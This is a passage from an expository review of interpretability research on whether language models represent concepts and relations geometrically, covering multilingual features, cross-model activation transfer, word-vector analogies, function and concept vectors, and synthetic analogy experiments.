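To measure how often languages share features, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and counted the features active in both versions as a fraction of those active in either. The overlap was largest in the middle layers, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, which do not share an alphabet. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) supports the finding about the last layers, where changing a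 small set of language features was enough to change the output language.

### A shared space in the middle layers

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that a model trained on several kinds of data gives inputs with similar meanings similar representations in its middle layers, whether the inputs are English, Chinese, computer code, pictures or sounds. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central "hub" in the brain integrates information from "spokes" such as the visual and auditory areas.

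They state the hypothesis as a comparison:

sim(M(w), M(w′)) > sim(M(w), M(u))

Here w could be a Chinese sentence, w′ its English translation and u an unrelated English sentence. M gives the model's activation for each, and sim is the cosine of the angle between two activations. The comparison with u is needed because a raw similarity is hard to interpret in a space with thousands of dimensions.

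On 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations were clearly closer to each other than unrelated sentences were, but only in the middle layers. The team also used the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an earlier layer to show which token that layer's activation is nearest to. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its activations from layer 17 until almost the end were nearer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, English text instead passed through a stage closer to Chinese. BLOOM, whose training data had a more even mix of languages, had no clear intermediate language but still placed translations close together. A model can therefore have a shared space without translating everything into English.

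Interventions give mixed support for the idea that models represent the same concept across languages. Wu and colleagues steered Llama-3's continuations of Spanish and Chinese texts by adding the difference between its representations of "Good" and "Bad", then repeated this with the corresponding Spanish or Chinese words. In Spanish, the English words raised the average sentiment score from 0.143 to 0.159 and the Spanish words raised it to 0.175, but both changes were smaller than the variation between runs. In Chinese, the English words barely changed the score, from 0.178 to 0.179, and the Chinese words lowered it to 0.153. These results are weak evidence for their conclusion that steering across languages works consistently.

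Their experiment with colours is more convincing. They showed Chameleon, a model for text and images, a picture with two colours and replaced its activations for one of them with a vector computed from colour words. The model then had to name both the new colour and the unchanged one, so repeating the inserted word was not enough. At the best layer, it named both in over 80 percent of 48 cases.

However, a concept's representations in two languages can be close without being identical. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) tries to make a model's factual judgements equally good in all languages by rotating its activations for other languages until they best match the English ones. The rotation preserves all distances and loses no information, so any improvement must come from aligning the coordinates. If a classifier works only after such a rotation, the concepts have the same arrangement in both languages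 but somewhat different positions.

### Do separate models converge?

A single model would naturally share representations across languages because it processes them all with the same weights. Two models trained separately share no weights, and their activations may have different numbers of dimensions. A concept's position can therefore match across the two models only relative to other concepts.

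In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that such relative positions are converging. As vision models and language models grow, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways, even though one kind receives pictures and the other text. The researchers proposed that the models are converging on a "shared statistical model of reality" and compared it to Plato's ideal forms.

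Much of the evidence consists of similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that these scores rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how all the items in a set relate to one another in each model. For two unrelated representations, CKA is above zero and grows with the number of dimensions per item. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For a model with 24 layers and one with 32, that match is the highest of 768 comparisons and may be high by chance.

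Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the items, so that each picture was compared with the wrong caption, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score that counts how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. More capable models thus increasingly match in which items are close to one another, but not in the distances between them.

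This weaker form of convergence would not be enough for the geometric account of analogy. Two models can both place "fox" near "wolf" and "donkey" near "horse" even if the offset from "wolf" to "fox" matches the offset from "horse" to "donkey" in only one of them.

Other critics object to the Platonic philosophy. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but points out that the statistical model of reality that Huh and colleagues describe is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may be spurious correlation. Whether models' representations align doesn't depend on the philosophy, since models could come to resemble one another simply because their training data, all produced by people, is about the same things.

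Features found by sparse autoencoders allow a more direct comparison of concepts. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same text through two models and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other that was active on the most similar tokens. They checked whether the paired features were arranged alike in both models, for instance whether two features far apart in one were also far apart in the other. In the middle layers, the arrangements were much more similar than with random pairings.

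This result covers only features that were matched with a counterpart. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation and other non-concepts, which raised the scores considerably, and kept only pairs that shared at least one of their top tokens. Earlier work had found that a notable share of features appear in only one autoencoder. Several of the models were also closely related, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

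### Moving "France" from one model to another

Even a high similarity score does not mean that one model could use another's activations. CKA does not change when a researcher rotates one of the spaces, so two models can get a perfect score even if every concept points in a different direction. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, using small models that each learned a single language. When they used a sentence's activation in one model to look up its translation in another, they found the right sentence 0.2 percent of the time. After a single rotation, they found it 88.7 percent of the time, yet CKA was 0.713 in both cases.

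A few directions with a large spread can also dominate CKA. Suppose one coordinate of an activation ranges from −10 to 10 and represents the topic, while another ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 and distinguishes France from Germany. Two models that match on the first coordinate but not the second would have a CKA score close to 1, but if one of them received the other's activation for "France", it could name the wrong capital.

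In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford tested whether one model can use another's representation. They gave a recipient model the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin". They then took a donor model's activation at the word "France", transformed it, and put it in place of the recipient's activation at "Germany". The transfer succeeded if the recipient then answered "Paris".

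The transformation is

ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

where z_A is the donor's activation, μ_A and μ_B are the average activations of donor and recipient, R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and s is a single number that adjusts the scale. To find R, the team took facts that both models know and computed the rotation that brings the donor's activations closest to the recipient's for the same subjects. This takes one direct calculation, with no gradual training.

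For example, suppose the donor has France at (1, 0), Germany at (0, 1), Spain at (−1, 0) and Italy at (0, −1) in two dimensions, while the recipient has them at (5, 7), (3, 5), (5, 3) and (7, 5). The donor's average is (0, 0) and the recipient's is (5, 5). A quarter turn anticlockwise, followed by doubling and adding (5, 5), maps all four correctly. If the donor has Portugal, a country not used in the fit, at (−1, −1), the same rule predicts (7, 3) for the recipient.

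The test covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 base models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. It used 8,800 facts involving 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. None of the subjects in the final test were used to fit the rotation. Transfer accuracy ranged from 34 to 46 percent across the pairs, with a median of 41 percent. Controls such as random rotations never exceeded 2.2 percent.

The right comparison for the 41 percent is 55 percent, the median when the team inserted the recipient's own activation for "France". A rotated activation from another model is thus about three quarters as effective as the recipient's own. Even the recipient's own activation often fails, probably because a single swap leaves traces of "Germany" elsewhere in the computation.

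More flexible transformations rarely did better than the rotation. A small trained network beat it for one pair of models and did worse for 11. Rotating from model A to B and then from B to C kept a median 99 percent of the accuracy of going straight from A to C. With only 256 dimensions per model, the rotation kept a median 74 percent of its accuracy, so a fairly small part of each latent space contains most of the information the recipient model needs.

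The 12 models learned from large collections of text that may well overlap. Zhou and colleagues avoided most of this problem by training each model on separate data in one language. The data for the other languages contained at most 0.1 percent English. They fitted their rotation on whole translated sentences, then used it unchanged to move countries from the English model into five others. The intervention succeeded in 66 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 76 to 98 percent when they used the receiving model's own activations. These figures are not comparable with the 41 percent in *Plato’s Key*, because Zhou and colleagues counted a success whenever the donor's answer became more likely, which would happen half the time by chance. They describe this as flipping the prediction, but a model could pass their test while still rating its original answer as more likely than the donor's.

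The success of these rotations does not contradict Gröger and colleagues, who asked whether vision and language models grow more alike as they improve. The transfer experiments test whether particular language models are similar enough for one task. There is some evidence that rotations also work between language and vision models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes fitting a rotation on words, then using it to transfer vectors for other concepts from a language model to image models, including some trained without text. It reports that the vectors steered both kinds of model.

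### What factual recall leaves untested

In *Plato's Key*, the donor model supplies only an activation representing the subject, such as France. The recipient's prompt already contains the relation, in the words "The capital of", and the recipient's later layers look up the answer in its own weights. Cheng and colleagues therefore call the donor's activation a key. The experiment shows that two models can identify France in interchangeable ways, but it does not test whether they represent the relation between a country and its capital in the same way.

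A rotation would preserve any parallel relations in the donor. If the step from *Persuasion* to Jane Austen equals the step from *1984* to George Orwell, the two steps remain equal after any rotation and change of scale. Finding such a pattern in one model therefore gives researchers some reason to expect it in others. However, a rotation cannot make steps parallel if they were not already parallel in the donor.

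The team also gave the method the matching pairs of activations, France with France and Germany with Germany, whereas a solver who compares the atom to the solar system has to discover the pairs. The alternatives that Cheng and colleagues tried included Wasserstein Procrustes, which researchers normally use when they do not know which points correspond. It did significantly worse than the ordinary rotation for 16 of the 20 pairs of models, even though the task was only to match concepts with themselves.

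## Relations as offsets, linear maps and task vectors

The second premise of the geometric account is that a relation has a reusable form in latent space. It concerns how a model gets from France to Paris, which can differ between two models even if they identify France in interchangeable ways.

Researchers have looked for three forms that a relation might take inside a language model. An offset is a fixed vector added to the first item's vector to get the second's. A linear map is a matrix that multiplies the first item's vector to get the second's. A function vector, or task vector, makes the model apply the relation, but the model's later layers compute the answer.

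### King, man, woman

The offset is the oldest of the three and comes from word embeddings, lists of numbers that a small network learns for each word from large amounts of text. Unlike an activation, a word's embedding is the same in every sentence. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, reported that each relation has a characteristic offset, and that king − man + woman gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". With this method they correctly answered almost 40 percent of a set of analogy questions about grammar and outperformed earlier systems on a benchmark of semantic relations.

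Suppose word vectors have only two coordinates, gender and royalty, with "man" at (1, 1), "woman" at (3, 1), "king" at (1, 5) and "queen" at (3, 5). The step from "man" to "woman" is (2, 0). Adding it to "king" gives (3, 5), which is "queen". The four words are the corners of a parallelogram, so psychologists call this the parallelogram model of analogy.

With real word vectors, adding the offset almost never gives the exact vector of another word, so the usual test accepts the nearest word. Most researchers also exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) examined the effect of that exclusion on a standard set of about 19,500 problems in 14 categories, such as capitals, currencies and plurals. When he allowed every word as an answer, the nearest word was the starting word ("king" in this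 example) 93 percent of the time, and the word in the place of "woman" another 5 percent.

This happens, for example, if "man" stays at (1, 1) and "king" at (1, 5), but "woman" is at (1.4, 1), "queen" at (2, 5.5) and "throne" at (−1, 5). The landing point is now (1.4, 5), which is 0.4 from "king" and about 0.8 from "queen", so the answer is "king". Excluding "king" makes "queen" the answer. But "queen" would also be the answer if the solver ignored "man" and "woman" and took the nearest neighbour of "king", or even if it subtracted the step instead of adding it, since (0.6, 5) is about 1.5 from "queen" and 1.6 from "throne". A correct answer in this space therefore shows only that "queen" is close to "king".

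Linzen ran the same controls on real embeddings. In one of his three spaces, the usual method solved 60 percent of the problems overall. For plurals, simply taking the nearest neighbour of the starting word got 70 percent right, and moving in the opposite direction still got 45 percent right. He also reversed the problems, asking for the capital given the country instead of the country given the capital. The offset is the same in both directions, so a test of offsets should give the same score, but accuracy for common capitals fell from 90 to 53 percent. The usual method always beat the controls, so offsets contribute something, but the margin varied widely between categories.

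*The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) found the same dependence on similarity in two other methods that outperform the plain offset. A survey, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), adds that the offset method gets worse as the two related words become less similar. The method therefore works best when surface resemblance is already enough to identify the answer.

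The example above may suggest that the trouble lies in short offsets, but short offsets do no harm if they match. The answer is "queen" and not "king" only if the landing point is past the halfway line between them, which requires

|u| cos θ > |v| / 2

where u is the step from "man" to "woman", v is the step from "king" to "queen", and θ is the angle between the two steps. Shrinking both steps by the same factor changes nothing. If they are equally long, "queen" beats "king" whenever the angle is less than 60 degrees. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) accordingly concludes that the central problem is that the offsets are not similar enough, and not that they are small. Sixty degrees is a generous margin in a space where unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, which makes the 93 percent more damaging.

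Some relations cannot be offsets. If the offset from "hot" to "cold" is v, the offset from "cold" to "hot" is −v, so a single offset for "opposite" would have to be zero. Chicago and Springfield are both in Illinois, so their offsets to the state can be equal only if the two cities occupy the same point. Linzen suspects that this is why accuracy on American cities and their states fell from 69 to 17 percent when he reversed the problems.

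### Parallelograms in and around language models

Sparse autoencoder features should, in principle, be cleaner than word embeddings, because each one is meant to represent a single concept. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for parallelograms among the features of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They computed the difference between every pair of feature vectors and clustered the differences, expecting each relation to form its own cluster, but the first search found mostly noise.

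To find out why, they looked at the model's activations in its early layers, where many features correspond to a single token. Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern did not form a good parallelogram there either. Word length was one of the strongest directions among the differences, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names. Removing such distracting directions made the clusters tighter and the parallelograms clearer.

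The removal method makes this result less impressive than it looks. Linear discriminant analysis takes word pairs already labelled by relation and keeps the directions in which pairs with the same label agree and pairs with different labels differ. This guarantees some improvement, which can be large in a space with thousands of dimensions. A better test would be whether pairs that weren't used to choose the directions also form parallelograms.

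Even if models do not store parallelograms, the parallelogram could still describe what makes an analogy good. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*. They gave 846 analogy problems to six language models and compared the models' answers with people's answers from an earlier study. Another 390 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how similar the relations in the two word pairs were. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to", the models' answer "shock" scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62.

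Five of the six models scored higher than people on average, but by at most 0.18 points. The difference came from a long tail of weak human answers. In a comparison of only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and two did worse.

Liu and colleagues measured the geometry with GloVe, a set of word embeddings separate from all six models. The better a model's answers fitted the parallelogram compared with people's, the larger the model's advantage in the ratings. Closeness to the third word of the problem did not help, and in one analysis it counted against an answer. The parallelogram was less successful at predicting which answers people and models would give. Ranking words by their closeness to the third word worked better over the full range of answers, although the parallelogram did better among the top few dozen candidates. Retraining GloVe to favour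 parallelograms raised the share of model answers that matched its top-ranked word from 6.3 to 13 percent.

The team also looked for parallelograms inside four of the models. In GloVe, the standardised coefficient linking parallelogram fit to human ratings was 0.193. In the models' activations, it was between 0.033 and 0.094 for isolated words, and lower still when the words appeared in the analogy. This fits poorly with the idea that the models answer by completing parallelograms. The result calls for caution, though, because a strong but irrelevant direction could hide a parallelogram from this measure, as word length did for Li and colleagues.

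### A matrix for each relation

A linear map avoids the logical problems of the offset. It has the form

o ≈ Ws + b

where s is the model's activation for the subject, such as *Persuasion*, o is the final activation from which the model predicts the answer, W is a matrix and b is a vector. W and b belong to the relation, so "author of" has one pair and "capital of" another. An offset is the special case in which W leaves s unchanged.

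Suppose the first coordinate for a city represents its state and the second distinguishes cities within that state, with Chicago at (3, 1) and Springfield at (3, −2). A matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero sends both cities to (3, 0), which can stand for Illinois. A matrix that reverses the sign of a temperature coordinate swaps "hot" and "cold". A rotation is also a linear map, so a single matrix can move every day to the next on the circle of days, including Thursday to Friday, while adding a single fixed vector cannot.

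Hernandez and colleagues estimated such maps in *Linearity of relation decoding in transformer language models* (2024). They started from a prompt that states the relation and names one subject, with activation s₀ and final activation o₀. They then calculated how quickly each number in the final activation changes when each number in s₀ changes slightly. These rates form a matrix J, known as the Jacobian, and for subjects close to the first one

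o ≈ o₀ + J(s − s₀)

This has the form Ws + b, with W = J and b = o₀ − Js₀. The team averaged W and b over a few example subjects, scaled up W because the raw estimate was too small, and applied the resulting map to other subjects.

In GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the linear map gave the same answer as the model more than 60 percent of the time for almost half of the 47 relations tested. It did much worse on others, and nearly always failed to get from a company to its chief executive, although the model could name the chief executives of dozens of companies. A model can therefore recall the facts in a relation without having a single linear map for it.

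Where the map works, it is good evidence for the second premise, because the same W and b work for subjects that weren't used to estimate them. But the prompts in these experiments state the relation in words, as the prompts about capitals did in *Plato's Key*. In an analogy problem, the solver sees only the pair, such as *Persuasion* and Jane Austen, and has to work out that the relation is authorship.

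### Vectors that set the task

When a prompt shows a relation only through examples, the model must represent which relation it is before it can answer. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 2024) used activation patching on attention heads to look for that representation.

The method compares an intact prompt with a scrambled one. The intact prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then asks about "clean". The scrambled prompt pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", then asks about "clean" again, so the examples no longer show any consistent relation. The researcher runs the scrambled prompt but replaces one head's output with the average output of that head on intact prompts. The effect of the head is

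P(dirty | scrambled prompt, with the replacement) − P(dirty | scrambled prompt)

The researcher averages this effect over many prompts and tasks, then picks the heads with the largest average effects. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of these heads' average outputs on antonym prompts. If the researcher adds this vector to the model's activations on the prompt "fast:", with no examples, the model tends to answer "slow".

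Researchers add a function vector to an activation, as they would an offset, but the vector indicates the task, which here is to find an antonym. The later layers then find the antonym of whatever word is in the prompt. The same vector should therefore make the model answer "slow" to "fast:" and "fast" to "slow:", which an offset from "fast" to "slow" could not do.

Function vectors also work in prompts laid out differently from the ones they came from, and even in ordinary prose. Many researchers therefore took them to be the model's representation of the relation itself. If they are, they would be strong evidence for the second premise and for the fourth, that the model uses the shared form when it answers, because the method selects them for their effect on the answer.

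### One relation in three formats

A representation of "antonym" should be the same whether the question is open-ended or multiple-choice. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested this in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, using two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen 2.5. They chose seven relations: antonym, synonym, category ("apple" to "fruit"), cause and effect ("rain" to "wet"), translation, present to past tense, and singular to plural. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. There were 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, or 1,050 in total.

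They built function vectors by activation patching, as Todd and colleagues had done, but measured the effects over all three formats. They then looked for heads whose output depends on the relation and not on the format. For each head, they computed the similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 pairs in all. They compared these similarities with a table that has a 1 for each pair that shares a relation and a 0 for every other pair. A head scores well if its output for an English antonym prompt resembles its output for a multiple-choice antonym prompt more than its output for an English synonym prompt. Neuroscientists use the same technique, representational similarity analysis, on brain recordings. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads.

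The function vectors depended heavily on the format. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, whatever the relation. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice ones. They still grouped by format when the model had to answer with a word, so the letter answers in multiple-choice prompts don't explain the difference. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though the format still had some effect, with an average cosine of 0.55 within a question type.

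Function vectors and concept vectors also come from different attention heads. In all four models, no head was in the top five for both, although the top heads for each are in similar layers. The rankings overlap more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, 28 heads are in the top 100 for both, compared with about ten expected by chance among the model's 1,024 heads.

Function vectors may have more in common than the right angles between them suggest. Suppose a function vector has three coordinates, the first for open-ended questions, the second for multiple-choice questions and the third for the relation. The antonym vector could be (3, 0, 1) in the open-ended format and (0, 3, 1) in the multiple-choice one. Their cosine is only 0.1, although both represent "antonym" in the same way. The multiple-choice vector for synonyms could be (0, 3, −1), and its cosine with the multiple-choice antonym vector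 is 0.8. This reproduces the reported pattern even though the relation has a stable direction. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared direction would show up in the cosine, but a large format component can keep the cosine low even when the direction is shared. Subtracting the average vector for each format before comparing would show whether the relation has a shared direction.

Another of their experiments suggests that function vectors do share something across formats. They copied each head's output from intact prompts in one format into scrambled prompts in another. The best head from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer to open-ended English questions by 0.23. In the other direction, the best head raised the probability by only 0.02. In all six combinations of formats, the most effective heads included at least one of the original top five for function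 vectors and none of the top five for concept vectors.

### Steering "salty"

Steering shows the difference between the two kinds of vector more directly. Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts that mixed three English antonym pairs with two English-to-French translations and ended with a new word. Without steering, the models tended to translate it. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49 percent to "sa", the first token of the French "salé", and 2 percent to the antonym "sweet".

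The researchers then added an antonym vector from each of the three formats. The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most, and by how many percentage points.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

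The function vector works best when it comes from prompts in the same format as the test. The vector from French prompts makes the model start a French word, such as "sucré" or "doux", and the vector from multiple-choice prompts makes it open a bracket, as if to choose an option. All three concept vectors lead to "sweet". Across all relations, concept vectors usually had a smaller effect than function vectors from the matching format, but their effect depended less on the format of the prompts they came from.

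Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French answers almost as strongly as those from French prompts did, so the vectors seem to carry a general signal for a foreign language rather than French words in particular. With concept vectors, the prompt determines the language of the answer. When Opiełka and colleagues used prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations, a concept vector from English prompts made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" for "vivo".

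An earlier study by the same team suggests that this stability has limits. When Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) steered Llama 3.1 on a similar task in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, concept vectors from French prompts worked as well as those from English ones, but those from multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect. The later study chose the number of heads and the strength of the vector separately for each model to maximise the average effect across formats, which may explain part of the improvement.

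### Does the model use the concept vector?

Concept vectors fit the second premise better than function vectors do, since they represent a relation in much the same way across languages and prompt formats. But they are a problem for the fourth premise, because activation patching, which is meant to find the components that produce the answer, selected different heads from the ones that carry concept vectors. The answers in these tests seem to depend mainly on a representation closer to "antonym in a multiple-choice question" than to "antonym" in general.

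In the 2025 study, the model answered 132 of 300 open-ended prompts incorrectly, but for some of these its concept vector still matched the relation in the examples. Opiełka and colleagues describe the concept heads as detectors whose output the later layers may or may not use. Some of the errors may be harmless, because many words have several reasonable antonyms and the test accepts only one. For example, "fresh" is a reasonable antonym of "salty" when describing water. Even so, researchers cannot conclude from a correct concept vector that the model will answer correctly.

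Concept vectors are also weak when the prompt contains no examples. When Llama 3.1 70B was given only a bare word, adding an antonym function vector produced the right answer 58 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for an antonym concept vector. Concept vectors are much more effective in the ambiguous prompts, which already contain antonym pairs. In the later study, Opiełka and colleagues infer that function vectors are needed to start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt has already suggested.

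If that is right, activation patching was a poor test of whether the model uses its concept vectors. The scrambled prompt contains no consistent relation, so there is nothing for a concept vector to strengthen. Patching one head at a time can also miss a head if other heads perform the same function. So the heads that patching did not select may still matter on ordinary prompts.

Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations. The concept heads may detect the relation and pass it to the function-vector heads, which apply it. Or the concept heads may be a backup that runs alongside and normally makes no difference. Switching off all the concept heads on intact prompts would help decide between them. If the first explanation is right, the function vector should weaken and the model should make more mistakes. If the second is right, little should change until the function-vector heads are switched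 off too. Until someone runs this test, we know from the steering results only that concept vectors can influence an answer, not that they normally do.

### No general vector for "next"

Not every relation has a concept vector. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues also looked for concept vectors for "previous" and "next". Some of their prompts used familiar lists, as in Monday to Tuesday, "a" to "b" and "seven" to "eight". Others showed a row of words or letters containing a star, and the task was to name the item just before or after the star.

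No head in the model represented "next" the same way across these tasks. The best head for "previous" and "next" scored 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match between a head's outputs and the relations, compared with 0.75 for relations such as antonym and category. The concept vectors instead grouped by list or by type of item. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 98 percent of the list questions and 62 percent of the star questions correctly, so it must have other ways to find the next item. The researchers think the model did badly on letter-string analogies with a reordered alphabet because it lacks a general representation of "next".

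A search for fixed vectors could find a concept vector for "next" even though moving to the next day is a rotation on the circle of days. The vector only has to mark the relation, not perform the step, just as the antonym vector does not have to contain the word "sweet". A model could combine one fixed marker for "next" with a rotation for days and a different operation for the alphabet. The researchers acknowledge that the marker itself might have a nonlinear form, which their method would not detect. They tested only two models, both from the Llama 3.1 family.

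Another possibility is that "next" is one relation in English but several in the model. Recalling that Tuesday follows Monday requires memory, while finding the word after a star requires only copying from the prompt. That difference cannot be the whole explanation, because concept vectors for antonyms still work fairly well when the format changes between open-ended and multiple-choice, even though only the multiple-choice prompts contain the answer. Training may have favored learning a general "antonym" more than a general "next". According to work by Merullo and colleagues, cited by Opiełka and colleagues, whether a relation can be decoded linearly depends on how often the concepts occur in the training data.

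The second premise must therefore be tested separately for each relation, and the relations with the best evidence are mostly lexical or grammatical. The comparison of the atom to the solar system depends on higher-order relations such as CAUSES, which connect whole statements, whereas the cause-and-effect prompts in the Amsterdam experiments connect single words, such as "rain" and "wet". A vector that is stable across such word pairs might not be able to represent which body attracts and which revolves.

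## How relations line up across distant domains

The third premise of the geometric account is that a model can match the sun with the nucleus only if the relations within the solar system have the same arrangement in latent space as the relations within the atom. A stable vector for "antonym" does not help with this. Researchers have looked for matching arrangements in invented facts, everyday metaphors, word pairs and short stories.

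### Two invented domains

Minegishi and colleagues' standard setup has 20 invented entities, split into two sets of ten. In the first set, every ordered pair of entities has a relation label drawn at random from 10,000 options. The second set has the same relations between corresponding entities. For example, if entity 3 has relation 812 to entity 7, then entity 3's counterpart has relation 812 to entity 7's counterpart.

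A transformer with one layer and one attention head then learns three kinds of fact. A single-step fact links two entities in the same set by a relation. A two-step fact chains two relations, as in "father's sister". A counterpart fact links an entity to its counterpart in the other set, with a special token, f, between them. The team held back a tenth of the two-step facts and a tenth of the counterpart facts for testing.

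The model first memorised the training facts, then learned to complete two-step facts it had not seen, and only later learned to name withheld counterparts. This last ability, which the team calls analogical reasoning, was also much more sensitive to the details of training.

| Training condition | Effect on naming withheld counterparts |
|---|---|
| 100 relation labels | never learned |
| 1,000 relation labels | learned, then gradually lost |
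| 90 percent of counterpart facts withheld | never learned |
| many single-step facts removed | fails as more are missing |
| weight decay of 0.01 or 0.1 | learned sooner |
| weight decay of 1 | never learned |
| activations of 64 numbers, down from 128 | almost never learned |
| activations of 512 numbers | harder to learn |

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training, which usually discourages memorisation. The model still learned two-step facts under the strongest weight decay and when many single-step facts were missing. Models with more layers struggled to find counterparts at first, but did well once the team adjusted the learning rate.

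The failure with 100 labels suggests that the model relies heavily on labels being nearly unique. Ten entities form 90 ordered pairs, so with 10,000 labels nearly every label occurs just once in each set and identifies one pair of entities and the matching pair in the other set. With only 100 labels, many pairs share a label, and the model has to tell entities apart by their combinations of relations. Real relations are more like this harder case, since many pairs can share the same relation. Gravitational attraction, for example, holds between any two bodies.

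The standard test also checks only one pair per run, because each set has ten entities and a tenth of the pairs are withheld. But the model succeeded in larger runs too, with up to 50 entities in each set.

### Close together or parallel

When the model succeeds, its attention head copies information about the starting entity to the position of f, where the model adds it to f's own vector. The sum is close to the vector for the counterpart:

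e_t ≈ e_s + f

Here e_s is the starting entity and e_t is its counterpart. Because f is the same for every entity, any two entities and their counterparts form a parallelogram, as in the example of "king" and "queen". The second set of entities is a copy of the first, shifted by f, so the step from the sun to the planet would equal the step from the nucleus to the electron.

Minegishi and colleagues track this arrangement with two measures. The first, Dirichlet energy, adds up the squared distances between counterparts:

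E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

where h_i is the vector for entity i, and A_ij is 1 if i and j are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The second, parallelism, is the cosine of the angle between f and the displacement from an entity to its counterpart:

cos(h_t − h_s, f)

Parallelism is 1 if the displacement points in exactly the direction of f. For h_t, the team uses the vector that the model stores for the counterpart at its output step. During training, the energy fell before the model could name withheld counterparts, and parallelism rose as the model learned to name them.

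The two measures can disagree, as these two arrangements in two dimensions show.

| | Sun | Planet | Nucleus | Electron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Second arrangement | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

In the first arrangement, the displacement is (3, 2) both from the sun to the nucleus and from the planet to the electron. With f = (3, 2), parallelism is perfect. Each squared distance is 9 + 4 = 13, so the energy is 26 if each pair counts once. (The formula counts each pair in both orders, which doubles the total.)

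In the second arrangement, the displacements are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the energy is only 2. But they point in opposite directions, and no single f fits both. The sun is also at the same point as the electron, so a model that matched it to the nearest item in the atom would be wrong. Low energy means counterparts are close together, which is neither necessary nor sufficient for their relations to match.

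Energy also depends on scale. Halving every coordinate in the first arrangement cuts the energy to 6.5 without changing any angle. Minegishi and colleagues note that the energy can rise slowly late in training simply because the vectors keep getting longer.

### The same signs in Gemma 2

To look for this mechanism in a pretrained model, the team gave Google's Gemma 2 a puzzle in its prompt. Item 1 has relation *a* to item 2 and relation *b* to item 3. Item 6 has relation *a* to item 4 and relation *b* to item 7. If item 1 corresponds to item 6, what does item 3 correspond to? The answer is item 7. The team avoided the more obvious numbering of 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6 because a model could solve that puzzle by adding three.

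The two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 gave the right answer a probability of 74 percent. When the researchers removed the brackets and letters that marked the numbers as items, that probability fell to 9 percent, and 6 became more likely than the right answer. The same was true of 6 when they wrote the puzzle in the notation of their invented task. The model's success therefore depends heavily on the puzzle's format.

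In the later layers, the energy between counterparts fell as the probability of the right answer rose. This probability rose at later layers when the puzzles were larger, and Llama models behaved similarly. The same pattern appeared when Gemma 2 9B answered E-KAR, a set of 868 multiple-choice analogies in ordinary language. For E-KAR, the team measured the energy between the pair in the question and the correct option. Comparing it with the energy for the wrong options would show whether the fall is specific to the right answer.

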